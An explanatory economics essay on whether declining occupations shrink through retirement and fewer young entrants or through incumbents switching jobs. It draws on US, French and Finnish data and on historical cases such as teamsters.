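# How declining occupations shrink: retirement and missing entrants, or incumbents who retrain

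## How an occupation can shrink

An occupation declines when its number of workers or its share of total employment falls. Switchboard operators, telegraph operators, typesetters and coal miners all declined in the twentieth century, and artificial intelligence may cause many other occupations to decline within a few years. Some office occupations have already declined a long way. In *Fastest declining occupations*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of word processors and typists will fall from 40,400 in 2025 to 26,500 in 2035, and the number of telephone operators from 3,500 to 2,500.

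Figures like these give the size of an occupation at two dates but don't track the people in it. The number of typists could fall by a third because older typists retire and young people go into other work. This is called cohort replacement, a cohort being all the people born, or entering the labour market, in the same span of years. The occupation shrinks because the cohorts entering work choose it less often than the cohorts leaving work did. The number could also fall because incumbents, the people already in the job when the decline begins, move to other occupations (occupational switching). Or employers may dismiss incumbents, who then end up in worse work or in none.

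Different people bear the losses in each case. Under cohort replacement, hardly anyone has to give up a job, and any loss falls on young people who would have done well in the trade. Incumbents who switch have to learn other work, though for some of them the move is a promotion. Incumbents who are dismissed and don't recover can lose years of earnings. Most real declines probably include some of all three, so we need to ask how large each part is and whom it affects.

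### Switching, retraining and displacement

Retraining is only one way to switch occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard example in its *occupational separations* material is an accountant who becomes a manager, which can happen without a course. Discover Arkansas, a state labour market information service, lists changing careers, promotion into management and completing a retraining programme as separate reasons for leaving an occupation. Retraining here means organised learning, in a course or on the job, that prepares an incumbent for different work. A typist can switch to a reception job without retraining, or finish a bookkeeping course and then go back to typing. Evidence that many incumbents found new occupations therefore does not show, on its own, that retraining programmes moved them.

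Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work, whatever the worker does next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans were displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them had work again, 18.3 per cent were unemployed, and 15.7 per cent had left the labour force, neither having a job nor looking for one. Among those who had gone from one full-time wage job to another and reported their earnings, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62 per cent two years earlier.

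A displaced typist can later switch occupations, retire early, be unemployed, or stay in the occupation with a different employer. Establishing that incumbents were ruined therefore takes evidence on their later work and pay, not just a high rate of displacement.

### The accounting identity

Whatever the cause of a decline, the numbers have to add up:

*closing size = opening size + entrants − retirements and deaths − switches to other occupations − other exits from work*

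An entrant is anyone who takes up the occupation during the period, whether from school, another job or outside the workforce. Other exits include long unemployment, illness and leaving work to study or raise children. *Occupational separations* (Wolf and Lockard, 2018) gives the version that US government projections use, in which net change equals the number of people who enter from other occupations or from outside the labour force, minus the number who transfer out or leave the labour force. Wolf and Lockard add that the flows have no fixed relation to each other, so the number of entrants can't be inferred from the number of retirements. Even a shrinking occupation usually keeps hiring, because some of the jobs that people leave still need to be filled (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational openings and separations*).

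Many workers leave their occupations even in normal times. For 2016–26, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that in an average year 4.7 per cent of workers would leave the labour force and 6.4 per cent would switch occupation, with wide differences between occupations. These rates also limit how fast employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone. Since switching is normally more common than leaving the labour force, a historian who finds a lot of switching in a declining trade has not necessarily found anything unusual.

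An occupation of 1,000 people might lose 600 workers over a decade: 250 retire or die, 300 switch to other occupations, and 50 leave work for other reasons. It stays the same size if 600 people enter during that time, but shrinks to 600 if only 200 do. The last column of the table shows another way it could shrink to 600.

| | Stable decade | Fewer entrants | More switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening size | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
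| Entrants | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Retirements and deaths | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Switches | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Other exits | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Closing size | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

In the middle column, half of the leavers switched occupations and about two-fifths retired or died. Compared with the stable decade, only the number of entrants changed, and the missing 400 account for the whole decline. Both findings are correct, but the first describes gross exits and the second a change in flows. Much of the disagreement about declining occupations comes from treating a finding of one kind as if it refuted a finding of the other.

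The share of the decline attributed to switching also depends on the baseline. If nobody had switched during the decade in the middle column, the occupation would have ended at 900, so by that comparison switching accounts for 300 of the 400 lost. A claim that some flow explains a decline means little without a stated baseline.

*The Anatomy of Polarization* (Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues, 2026) uses a French register that follows about 1.9 million employees between 1984 and 2021. It sorts jobs into manual, routine (clerical, supervisory and production work) and abstract (managerial, professional and technical work). The routine share of employment fell from 69 to 53 per cent, an average of 0.41 percentage points a year. Net moves from job to job account for the whole decline. Moves from routine to abstract jobs lowered the share by 0.53 points a year, and moves from manual to routine jobs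 raised it by 0.11. Flows between routine jobs and non-employment made no net contribution, measured against the flow that would have held the routine share steady.

But the decline sped up from 0.09 points a year until 1993 to 0.52 points a year from 1994. The contribution of job-to-job moves changed only a little, from −0.34 to −0.44, while the balance with non-employment swung from +0.25 to −0.09. Cerina and colleagues attribute that swing to fewer people entering routine jobs from non-employment. They calculate that the later decline would have been 0.21 points a year if routine jobs had kept drawing their earlier share of recruits from non-employment. They reasonably lead their paper with this second result, since they set out to explain what began in 1994, but the first result is more useful for understanding what happened to French clerks and machine operators.

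In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) estimated how changes in the rates at which people entered and left routine jobs contributed to the decline of those jobs in the United States. The share of people aged 16 to 75 in routine jobs fell from a peak of 36.1 per cent to 27.0 per cent at the end of 2012. They recalculated the whole period several times, each time holding one set of monthly transition rates at its level before the decline. Holding the rate of hiring from unemployment steady made the fall 37 per cent smaller, and doing the same for hiring from outside the labour force made it 29 per cent smaller. Holding steady the rate at which routine workers left the labour force made almost no difference by 2012, though it reduced the fall up to 2007 by about 12 per cent. Because these calculations measure only the effect of changes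 in rates, they do not show that few routine workers left. They also omit direct moves between occupations, because a 1994 survey redesign broke that series.

The word "entrant" can mislead here. About half of the effect of lower hiring from unemployment came from people whose previous job had also been routine, such as former clerks and factory workers who no longer got back into routine work. Counted month by month, they are missing entrants, but over a decade they look much more like displaced incumbents. A shortfall of entrants can harm newcomers too. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the demographic groups behind the fall in routine work also account for a substantial part of the rise in non-employment and in low-wage manual work.

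### Change within cohorts and between them

Older sources seldom record flows. A census does record each person's age and occupation, usually every ten years, and with two of them a researcher can follow a birth cohort even without following any individual. Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, gives the usual formula in a chapter written with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman. In words, the change in an occupation's share of employment is the sum, over all cohorts, of two terms:

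*within-cohort part = cohort's average weight × change in the share of the cohort in the occupation*

*between-cohort part = change in the cohort's weight × average share of the cohort in the occupation*

A cohort's weight is its share of all employed people, and each average is over the two dates. Suppose a workforce has just two cohorts and the censuses are twenty years apart.

| | Weight, first census | Weight, second census | In the occupation, first census | In the occupation, second census |
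|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older cohort | 60% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Younger cohort | 40% | 80% | 4% | 3% |

The occupation's share of all employment falls from 7.6 to 4.0 per cent, a drop of 3.6 points. The within-cohort part is 0.4 × (−2) for the older cohort plus 0.6 × (−1) for the younger, or −1.4 points. The between-cohort part is −0.4 × 9 plus 0.4 × 3.5, or −2.2 points. Cohort replacement accounts for 61 per cent of the fall, and movement out of the occupation within cohorts accounts for the other 39 per cent.

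The within-cohort part doesn't show whether the people who left the occupation retrained, took worse jobs or stopped working. Suppose the older cohort has 1,000 members at work, 100 of them in the occupation. If 20 of the 100 retrain as technicians, the share in the occupation falls to 8.0 per cent. It also falls to 8.0 per cent if employers dismiss the 20 and they take jobs as cleaners at half the pay. If the 20 never work again, the share falls only slightly less, to 8.2 per cent (80 of the remaining 980 workers).

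The within-cohort part is also a net figure. As Wolf and Lockard point out, a cohort with 50 entrants and 100 leavers shows the same net loss as one with 150 entrants and 200 leavers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared age groups until its 2014–24 projections and got an average replacement rate of 23.5 per cent over ten years, which, taken literally, would mean that the average worker spends 42 years in one occupation. The direct measurements that replaced this method showed about 11 per cent of workers leaving their occupation in a single year.

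Subject to those limits, Vindas Quesada found from long runs of censuses that 53 per cent of the movement of US labour between agriculture, manufacturing and services from 1870 to 2010 took place between cohorts. The figure was 71 per cent for agriculture and 36 per cent for manufacturing. In *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, an earlier version of the work with data from 47 countries, Schoellman and Hobijn (2017) found that half of the within-cohort movement happens by age 30 and most of it by 40. Much of what the formula counts as within-cohort movement is therefore young people settling into work, and relatively little is mid-career change. However, these figures cover movement between industries, and a bookkeeper who leaves a farm supplier for a factory changes industry without changing occupation.

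Age also complicates the estimates, since older workers may stay put because of their age or because of their generation's schooling. Birth year plus age always equals the calendar year, so no statistical method can separate the effects of all three without an added assumption. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied men's departure from farm work in 52 countries, using regressions instead of the formula above. They attributed 56 per cent of the decline to differences between cohorts. When they assumed that age has no effect on leaving farm work at around 29 but allowed it an effect later, the figure dropped to 38 per cent. The pattern also varied widely between countries. In Brazil, men of every cohort left farming over time, whereas in Indonesia the share of each cohort in farming stayed roughly constant and the decline came from younger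 men who had never entered it.

### The data each method needs

Cohort decompositions need only repeated censuses or surveys. To measure gross exits, a researcher has to find the same people at a later date in linked records or a register, as in studies that trace incumbents from one census to the next. Studies that compare hiring or entry rates before and after a new machine arrives measure changes in flows. They need several periods of hiring or entry data, including at least one from before the decline.

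| Data | What they record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated censuses | Age and occupation of the population at each date | Gross exits and the destinations of leavers |
| Linked records | One person's occupation at two or more dates | Moves in between, and people whom researchers fail to match |
| Worker registers | Job and pay, typically every year | Work outside the register, and often the reason a job ended |
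| Displacement surveys | Reason for the job loss, present work and pay | People who left for any other reason |

Linking people's survey records over time loses some of them, which may bias the results. The monthly US survey samples addresses and does not follow households that move, so Cortes and colleagues could match only about 70 per cent of households from one month to the next. Many people move house when they retire and many others when they take a new job, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

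Errors in occupation codes are probably worse, because a clerk who describes the same job differently in two interviews is recorded as a switcher. Wolf and Lockard report that when economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared survey codes with employers' records, the two disagreed 42.4 per cent of the time for detailed occupations and 19.0 per cent for 22 broad groups. The Bureau therefore counts only moves between broad groups as switches. It does not count a seller of machine parts who becomes a shop assistant, and would not count a telephone operator who becomes a typist. Any rate of switching depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides occupations.

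Registers avoid some of these problems but have their own gaps. The French register leaves out self-employed craftsmen, farmers and doctors in private practice, so an employee who opens a workshop seems to have stopped working. It also doesn't reliably separate people without work from people who have not yet appeared in it. Cerina and colleagues therefore calculated the number of entrants as the remainder in the accounting identity, so that number includes any error in the other flows.

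## The view that decline runs through retirement and missing entrants

Changing occupation usually costs a worker of 55 more than a worker of 20. The older worker has spent decades acquiring skills that are useful in only one kind of work, a property economists call skill specificity. The older worker also has less time to recover the cost of retraining. Suppose a year of retraining costs $30,000 in fees and lost pay and raises later earnings by $2,000 a year. Someone who retrains at 25 recovers the money by about 40, but someone who retrains at 55 and retires at 65 never does. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, call the pull of existing skills the inertia effect and the shortage of remaining years the horizon effect.

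Both effects give older incumbents a reason to stay in a declining occupation and young people a reason not to join it. Employers may add to this pattern by hiring young workers into growing occupations and cutting back such hiring in shrinking ones, as Autor and Dorn (2009) suggest in *This Job is “Getting Old”*. An occupation could then shrink considerably over a few decades without many of its incumbents ever having to look for other work.

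In the model of careers by Vindas Quesada, Hobijn and Schoellman, labour leaves declining industries faster when retraining is expensive than when it is free. People choose their first industry knowing that a later move will be expensive, so more of them avoid declining industries from the start, and this more than makes up for the smaller number who move in mid-career. The model matches the careers of real cohorts only if the cost of retraining rises with age.

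### Occupations that aged as they shrank

If this reasoning is right, declining occupations should grow old. Autor and Dorn checked this with US census data for 1980 and survey data for 2005, which they sorted into 330 occupations covering all employment. They estimated a simple regression:

*change in mean age = α + β × change in the occupation's share of total employment + error*

The constant α measures the ageing of the whole workforce as the baby-boom generation grew older, about 3.3 years on average. The coefficient β measures how much more or less an occupation aged for each percentage point of total employment it gained. The estimate of β is −0.78, with a standard error of 0.18, so an occupation that lost one point aged 0.78 years more than average. Its share of workers under 30 also fell by 2.7 points relative to the average.

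A percentage point is a large loss, since the average share across the 330 occupations is only 0.3 per cent. On this estimate, an occupation of average size that halved would have aged just 0.12 years more than average. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. Autor and Dorn also found that occupations with more routine work in 1980 aged faster over the next 25 years, by 0.55 years for each standard deviation of routine content. They measured routine content at the start, so the later decline can't have caused it.

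An occupation also ages when its young incumbents leave, and over ten years this could account for the whole pattern. That objection is weaker over 25 years. Workers under 30 in 1980 were between 41 and 54 by 2005, and anyone under 30 in 2005 was at most four in 1980, so the missing young workers of 2005 were not incumbents from 1980. Some of them never joined the occupation, but others may have joined in the 1990s and left after a year or two, and the regression can't separate the two groups.

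It also can't show that older workers stayed. Suppose an occupation with 400 young workers and 600 older ones shrinks to 100 young and 300 older. Its older share has risen from 60 to 75 per cent, although half of the older workers' jobs have gone. Autor and Dorn's comparison of 722 local labour markets suggests that something like this happened. In places that began with more routine work, the share of workers in routine jobs fell further at every age, though most among the young. Among young workers with some college education, growth in better-paid professional and technical jobs offset much of the fall. Among older workers, with or without college, the offsetting growth was mostly in low-paid service and labouring jobs. Because these figures compare age groups at different dates, they don't establish that particular clerks became cleaners, but they don't fit the view that older workers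 simply stayed in their jobs until they retired.

European data show a similar pattern by birth year. Górka, Hardy and colleagues (2017) found that the most routine occupations aged faster than average, and that the mix of tasks changed much faster among workers born in the 1970s and 1980s than among those born earlier. In *Routine and Ageing?*, Lewandowski, Keister and colleagues found that the shift away from routine work between 1998 and 2015 was faster at ages 25 to 44 than among younger or older workers. Most of the change in that age group reflects a difference between cohorts rather than mid-career switching, because people aged 25 to 44 in 2015 had been 8 to 27 in 1998.

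### A model of an occupation under threat

Skill specificity can explain why older workers stay in a declining occupation, but not why any would join one. Cavounidis and colleagues built a model in which older workers do join. In the model, people expect an occupation to collapse but don't know when. The model leaves out skill, so young and old workers are equally productive.

Everyone lives for two periods, youth and old age. In the simplest version, people choose an occupation when young and keep it for life. Pay in the occupation falls as more people work in it. Each person also has some degree of distaste for the work, *d*, measured in the same units as pay, and anyone who does something else gets zero. A young person joins if

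*(w − d) + δ(E − d) > 0*

where *w* is pay now, *E* is the pay the person expects in the next period, and *δ* is the weight that people give to the future.

Before anyone sees a threat, people expect pay to stay the same, so *E* equals *w*. Then people learn of a new technology that may arrive in any period, with a fixed probability, and cut what employers will pay for any given number of workers. Cavounidis and colleagues call this waiting period anticipatory dread. Employers still want as many workers as before, but *E* has dropped, so some young people who would have joined now choose other work. The occupation therefore begins to shrink before the technology has replaced anyone. With fewer workers, pay rises until it compensates those who still join for the risk. This extra pay is the obsolescence rent.

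When the technology arrives, demand drops at once, but the workforce is still the size that suited the old conditions. Pay falls below its long-run level, then recovers a little as fewer people join, but settles lower than it was before the threat. Employment is highest before the threat, lower during the wait and lowest afterwards, whereas pay is highest during the wait.

To study ages, Cavounidis and colleagues let some workers change occupation when they become old. A share π of each generation gets this chance, after learning whether the technology has arrived. An older person who can move joins (or stays) if *d* is no greater than *w*, because only current pay matters with one period left. A young person may get stuck, and so joins only if

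*d ≤ [w + δ(1 − π)E] / [1 + δ(1 − π)]*

Suppose current pay is 100, expected pay next period is 80, δ is 0.9 and half of all workers can move. The limit for the young is (100 + 0.45 × 80) / 1.45, or about 94, compared with 100 for the old. People whose distaste lies between 94 and 100 turn the job down when young but will take it later if the technology still hasn't arrived, so the workforce ages. If enough workers can move, the occupation can even have more older workers than before the threat, while its total size falls.

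### Horse-team drivers, 1900–1930

Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, are the main historical test. The number of registered motor trucks in the United States rose from about 10,000 in 1910 to 250,000 in 1916, just over a million in 1920 and 3.5 million in 1929. Cavounidis and colleagues date the start of the waiting period to around 1910 and the arrival of the shock to about 1919, when the First World War had shown what trucks could do and the army was selling off its surplus trucks.

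They counted teamsters from the individual census returns, including the words people used to describe their jobs. The table also gives totals from a 1943 census report, which defined the occupation differently.

| Year | Teamsters, from individual returns | Share of employed men | Teamsters, 1943 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% | 361,308 |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | 443,735 |
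| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | 419,450 |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | 111,178 |

Both series fall in the 1910s and collapse in the 1920s, as the model predicts. The size of the 1910s fall is uncertain, since it is 17 per cent in the new count but only 5 per cent in the 1943 report.

The teamster workforce had already aged a little by 1910, and it aged more clearly over the next decade. To test whether fewer recruits alone explained this, Cavounidis and colleagues linked men's records from one census to the next. For each age, they calculated the share of men in other jobs who had become teamsters by the next census, and the share of teamsters still working at that census who were still teamsters. They then divided the rates for 1910–20 by those for 1900–10.

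Among men who were 20 in 1910 and 30 in 1920, entry was about 66 per cent of its earlier rate and retention about 80 per cent. Both figures were higher for older men and exceeded 100 per cent for the oldest, who had become more likely to take up driving horses, and less likely to give it up, just as trucks were coming into use. A general drop in mobility among older workers doesn't seem to explain this, because general labourers, a large group who often moved into and out of teamster work, showed no comparable pattern. In the 1920s, entry and retention fell below their 1900–10 rates at every age, but still fell least among older men.

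This is good evidence that the young responded first, but weaker evidence that incumbents stayed in the occupation as it declined. The lower retention of young teamsters means that more of them switched to other occupations. There were also only 51 per cent as many teamsters in 1930 as in 1920, and some of them were recent entrants, so fewer than 51 per cent of the 1920 teamsters can still have been in the occupation in 1930.

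Where they went depended on age. Of the men who left for another occupation in the 1920s, 12.8 per cent of those aged 26 to 35 at the end of the decade had become truck or tractor drivers, compared with 4.9 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. The older men were more likely to have become labourers (24.9 per cent, against 15.3 per cent of the younger group) or to have gone into farming, which was itself in decline (19.0 against 9.4 per cent). The younger men were more likely both to leave and to move into the occupation that was replacing their own.

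### What pay shows about supply and demand

An occupation may have fewer recruits because young people avoid it or because employers stop hiring them. The two causes look alike in a census, but employers should have to pay more if young people stay away while employers still want them, whereas pay should fall if employers want fewer workers.

To study teamsters' pay, Cavounidis and colleagues used union pay scales for drivers of two-horse teams in five cities from 1913 to 1931. They compared these with scales for seven trades that had paid similar wages in the 1890s. By 1919, teamsters' relative pay was 8.1 per cent above its 1913–16 level. It then fell by 19.8 per cent in one year and showed no clear recovery. This suggests that young men avoided the work during the 1910s and that employers stopped needing it in the 1920s.

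By the new count, the occupation lost about 71,000 men in the 1910s and 173,000 in the 1920s, so 71 per cent of the decline came in the second phase, after pay had collapsed. Using the 1943 totals, the share is 93 per cent. Young people avoiding the work can explain the start of the teamsters' decline, but not most of it. The occupation also lacked recruits in the 1920s, but by then falling demand was probably the main reason.

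A general wartime shortage of unskilled men could also explain the earlier rise in teamsters' pay, which was only marginally significant and began only in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. Cavounidis and colleagues argue against a wartime boom in haulage, noting that rail freight was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. But a labour shortage would also have raised teamsters' pay relative to that of carpenters and electricians. Building labourers were the only comparison trade that clearly broke the pattern, as expected from such a shortage. The pay scales have no figures for 1901–12, so nobody can check whether teamsters' pay had started to rise when trucks first became a plausible threat. The decline in young men's entry is the firmer result, since it doesn't depend on the pay data.

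Cavounidis and colleagues ran the same test on recent US data, using the probabilities of computerisation that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford published for 702 occupations in 2013. To exclude occupations in which computers had already cut demand, Cavounidis and colleagues selected 152 that grew between 2005 and 2013 and shrank by no more than 18 per cent over the next six years. From 2005 to 2019, employment grew about 2.0 per cent a year more slowly in occupations with a probability of one than in those with a probability of zero. Weekly earnings grew 0.23 per cent a year faster, and the average age of workers rose by an extra 0.055 years each year. Slower employment growth together with faster earnings growth points to a shortage of willing workers.

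However, average pay can rise because low-paid young workers have gone. When Cavounidis and colleagues used individual records and adjusted for age, schooling and other characteristics, the difference in pay growth over the whole period fell from 0.32 to 0.14 per cent a year and was no longer statistically significant. For 2013–19, the gap remained 0.91 per cent a year after the adjustment. But many occupations with high computerisation scores are badly paid, and several US states raised their minimum wages in those years, which could have produced some of that gap.

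A more basic limit of the test is that supply and demand can fall together, and the change in pay then shows only which fell further. If young people avoid an occupation while employers slowly cut back, pay may not change at all.

The possible replacement of truck drivers by self-driving vehicles prompted the study, but today's truck drivers only partly fit the model. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became less likely to enter truck driving relative to comparable occupations, and many older groups became more likely to. But entry among men aged 30 and under, who have the most to lose, fell only slightly more than in the comparison group.

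### New cohorts and the decline of farming

The largest body of evidence for cohort replacement concerns movement between industries. Using data from 47 countries, Schoellman and Hobijn attributed more than half of this movement to new cohorts. Vindas Quesada found that new cohorts account for 53 per cent of it in the United States, and the share is the same in a sample of 59 other countries. In those other countries, new cohorts account for 66 per cent of the change in agriculture and 48 per cent in services, but only 23 per cent in manufacturing.

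Porzio and colleagues attribute nearly half of the global decline in agricultural employment to new cohorts. Their estimates depend on how they treat age, much more so in poorer countries than in richer ones. In nine high-income countries, cohorts account for 59 per cent of the decline whether or not the calculation allows for older workers' reluctance to move. In 24 middle-income countries, allowing for it cuts the share from 56 to 27 per cent. Brazil, where men of every cohort left the land as they grew older, is therefore not just an exception. *Human capital growth* (Porzio and Rossi 2022) describes most countries as a combination of Brazil and Indonesia, with large movements both within cohorts and between them.

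Porzio and colleagues' figures cover only men aged 25 to 59. A boy who worked on a farm at 16 and had left for a factory by 24 counts as part of a cohort that farmed less, even though he changed jobs. Their cohort shares can therefore include a good deal of early switching.

Porzio and colleagues argue that later cohorts farmed less in large part because they had more schooling, which raises what people can earn elsewhere by more than it raises what they can earn on a farm. Within countries, one additional year of average schooling went with about 10 per cent less farm employment in a cohort. To get better evidence of causation, they collected 33 reforms of compulsory education and 77 political events, such as wars and independence, that may have changed access to school. In Mozambique, average schooling stagnated among children who reached school age during the independence war of 1964–75,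 and as adults they were more likely to farm than the earlier trend implied. After independence, schooling grew quickly and the pattern reversed. Across all the episodes, farm employment tended to fall faster from cohort to cohort when growth in schooling sped up.

Vindas Quesada's results fit this less well. He divided US workers into 16 groups by sex, marital status and education, and found that changes in the size of the groups accounted for only 16 per cent of movement between industries, and 10 per cent in agriculture. His four education levels may be too broad to capture much of what later cohorts learned, but a cohort effect could also have other sources. Budi-Ors points to migration. When families move to towns, more of the next generation grows up there, and people who grow up in towns are less likely to farm.

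If fewer young people farm, farm wages and food prices rise, so some other workers stay in farming. Porzio and colleagues estimate that the growth of schooling and other skills would have accounted for about 40 per cent of the decline in farm work if prices had stayed fixed, but only about 20 per cent once wages and prices had adjusted. The same adjustment should happen in any occupation that young people avoid. The obsolescence rent keeps some workers in the occupation, so it shrinks by less than young people's initial loss of interest would suggest.

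### From farms to machines

Farming is an imperfect guide to occupations that lose their work to a machine. Porzio and colleagues assume that a fall in employers' demand affects all cohorts similarly, and so appears as movement within cohorts. They attribute differences between cohorts to changes in supply, meaning what young people are able and willing to do. A new machine reduces demand, so under their method its direct effect belongs mostly in the within-cohort part. A large cohort share for farming therefore doesn't imply an equally large one for typesetters.

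However, an indirect effect probably does carry over. From the 1960s, new high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and maize raised output per farm worker, and countries that specialised in those crops needed fewer farm workers. Porzio and colleagues found that children in those countries then stayed in school longer. They estimate that such responses to falling demand for farm labour account for about half of the growth in skills across cohorts. Young people evidently do prepare for other work when an occupation's prospects worsen, even without school reform.

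The clothing trade is a closer parallel. Dressmakers and milliners (hat makers) made clothes to measure until factories and department stores took over their market. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of *Obsolescence Rents*, counted 409,403 women in these trades in 1900, 434,791 in 1910 and 234,790 in 1920. Between 1900 and 1910, the share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in them fell from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent, while the share among women over 55 fell only from 5.3 to 4.8 per cent. Fewer young women were apparently entering the trades before total employment collapsed, as the model predicts. There are no consistent pay data for these trades, so we can't use the wage test to tell whether young women chose to stay away or the shops had stopped hiring them.

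Teamsters also declined faster than farm workers. In Porzio and colleagues' main sample, the share of men in agriculture fell by an average of 2.1 per cent a year, at which rate it halves in about 33 years. Most of the original workforce reaches retirement in that time, so few incumbents need to move. The number of teamsters, by contrast, halved in ten years. Stable hands and carriage drivers declined faster still, since the car spread earlier than the truck. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of stable hands fell from 63,000 to 19,000, and the number of carriage drivers from 35,000 to 10,000. Even if nobody had joined either occupation in that decade, about 70 per cent of its workers would have had to leave, and few of them can have been close to retirement.

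## The view that decline runs through workers changing occupation

Census totals show that most stable hands had left their trade by 1920, but not what they did next. Researchers can learn that only by following the same people over time, as several have done for workers in routine jobs.

Workers commonly change occupation even when theirs is not declining. A clerk or machine operator often knows enough about an employer's business to supervise or manage part of it. If managerial and technical jobs grow while clerical jobs shrink, ordinary promotions can take many incumbents out of a declining occupation without dismissals or retraining courses. The best evidence for this view is *Occupational Mobility of Routine Workers* (Maczulskij, 2024), which uses Finnish data and attributes the decline of routine occupations and the growth of abstract ones largely to workers changing jobs. Moves into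 unemployment and retirement also contributed to the decline in routine manual work.

### Finland, 1970–2015

The detailed figures come from Maczulskij (2021), a working-paper version of the same study. It uses full population censuses before 1988 and registers of all permanent residents under 70 from 1988 onward. It divides employees into four groups: abstract, routine cognitive (mainly sales and clerical jobs), routine manual (production, craft, repair and machine work) and non-routine manual (cleaning and other services). The routine manual share of employment fell from 47 per cent in 1970 to 21 per cent in 2015. The routine cognitive share stayed at about 23 per cent until 1990, then fell to 18 per cent.

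Maczulskij compares two dates and divides people into continuing workers (employed at both), new workers (employed only at the later date) and departed workers (employed only at the earlier one). The change in a group's share of employment is then the sum of three terms:

*switching = change in the share among continuing workers*

*arrivals = n × (new workers' share − continuing workers' share, at the later date)*

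*departures = d × (continuing workers' share − departed workers' share, at the earlier date)*

Here *n* is the share of the later workforce who are new, and *d* is the share of the earlier workforce who have left. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| | Total change | Switching | Arrivals | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual, 1970–95 | −20.5 | −9.3 | −4.3 | −6.9 |
| Routine manual, 1995–2015 | −5.2 | −4.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
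| Routine cognitive, 1970–95 | −0.8 | −4.1 | −1.6 | +4.9 |
| Routine cognitive, 1995–2015 | −3.0 | −3.7 | −0.4 | +1.1 |

After 1995, workers changing occupation account for about four-fifths of the fall in routine manual work and more than all of the fall in routine cognitive work. But four-fifths of the total decline in routine manual work had happened by 1995, and switching accounts for less than half of that earlier fall. Retirement and death account for 5.7 of the 20.5 points.

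The formula also tends to overstate the role of switching, because it compares new workers with continuing workers who have already switched. Suppose a workforce of 1,000 includes 100 typists. Over twenty years, 500 people retire, 50 of them typists, and 500 young people replace them, 30 of whom become typists. Among the 500 who stay, switching reduces the number of typists from 50 to 30. The occupation has lost 40 people, 20 through switching and 20 because young people chose it less often than the retirees had. Yet the formula attributes the entire decline to switching, because new and continuing workers end up with the same share of typists.

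Something similar probably happened in Finland after 1995, when new workers appear to have raised the routine manual share by 0.7 percentage points. If they made up half of the 2015 workforce, about 22 per cent of them did routine manual work, compared with 26 per cent of all workers in 1995. They raised the share only because older workers had moved out of routine manual work and were even less likely to be doing it by 2015.

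Maczulskij also reports where routine workers were five years after a first observation. These are averages for 1995–2015.

| Five years later | Routine cognitive workers | Routine manual workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 59% | 66% |
| Abstract work | 15% | 6% |
| The other routine group | 3% | 3% |
| Non-routine manual work | 4% | 3% |
| Unemployed or outside the labour force | 8% | 11% |
| Studying | 2% | 2% |
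| Retired | 9% | 9% |

Routine cognitive workers were slightly more likely to have changed occupational group than to have stopped working. Among routine manual workers, 12 per cent had changed occupational group and 22 per cent were no longer working.

### Moves after a plant closed

People who change occupation by choice may have better prospects than those who stay, so their moves are poor evidence of what would happen to everyone else. Maczulskij therefore studied people who lost private-sector routine jobs because their plant closed or for other financial or production reasons. When a plant closes, everyone there loses their job, whatever their ability and whether or not they wanted to leave. The sample includes only people who had worked a full year in a plant with at least ten employees. Maczulskij recorded their occupation in the year before the job loss and their situation four years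 after it.

Former routine manual workers were 5.4 percentage points less likely to be in abstract work than former routine cognitive workers of similar age, education and relative pay, and 0.6 points more likely to be in non-routine manual work. Clerks therefore had better access to higher-level jobs than factory workers, even when both had left involuntarily. But the factory workers were 3.7 points less likely to be unemployed or outside the labour force, after controlling for their other characteristics.

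In the working paper, Maczulskij estimates an average earnings loss of 28 per cent four years after displacement. This figure depends heavily on people with no earnings, because Maczulskij adds one euro to everyone's earnings before taking logarithms. About three extra people with zero earnings in every hundred would be enough to produce it. Maczulskij also concludes in the working paper that routine manual workers adjusted less well than routine cognitive workers. In the 2024 version, that holds for women but not for men.

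The closures help show where people go when they have to leave. We can't use them to work out how much of the switching in the main results was forced, because the formula counts a promoted clerk the same way as a dismissed clerk who finds other work.

### French entrants and incumbents

Using the French register, Cerina and colleagues found that net moves between jobs equal the whole fall in the routine share since 1984, and that the fall sped up after 1994 because fewer people were recruited from non-employment. The first result looks different when clerical and supervisory jobs are separated from production jobs. The table gives average yearly changes in percentage points for 1984–2021.

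| | Total change | Moves between jobs | Flows to and from non-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | +0.02 | −0.22 | +0.24 |
| Routine manual | −0.43 | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| All routine work | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.00 |

Over the whole period, only production work shrank, from 34.3 to 18.3 per cent of employment, and moves between jobs account for less than half of its decline. Flows to and from non-employment seem unimportant in the combined figures because gains in clerical work cancel losses in production work. The case for switching is stronger after 1994, when clerical work was also declining, because moves between jobs then account for all of the clerical decline and just over half of the production decline.

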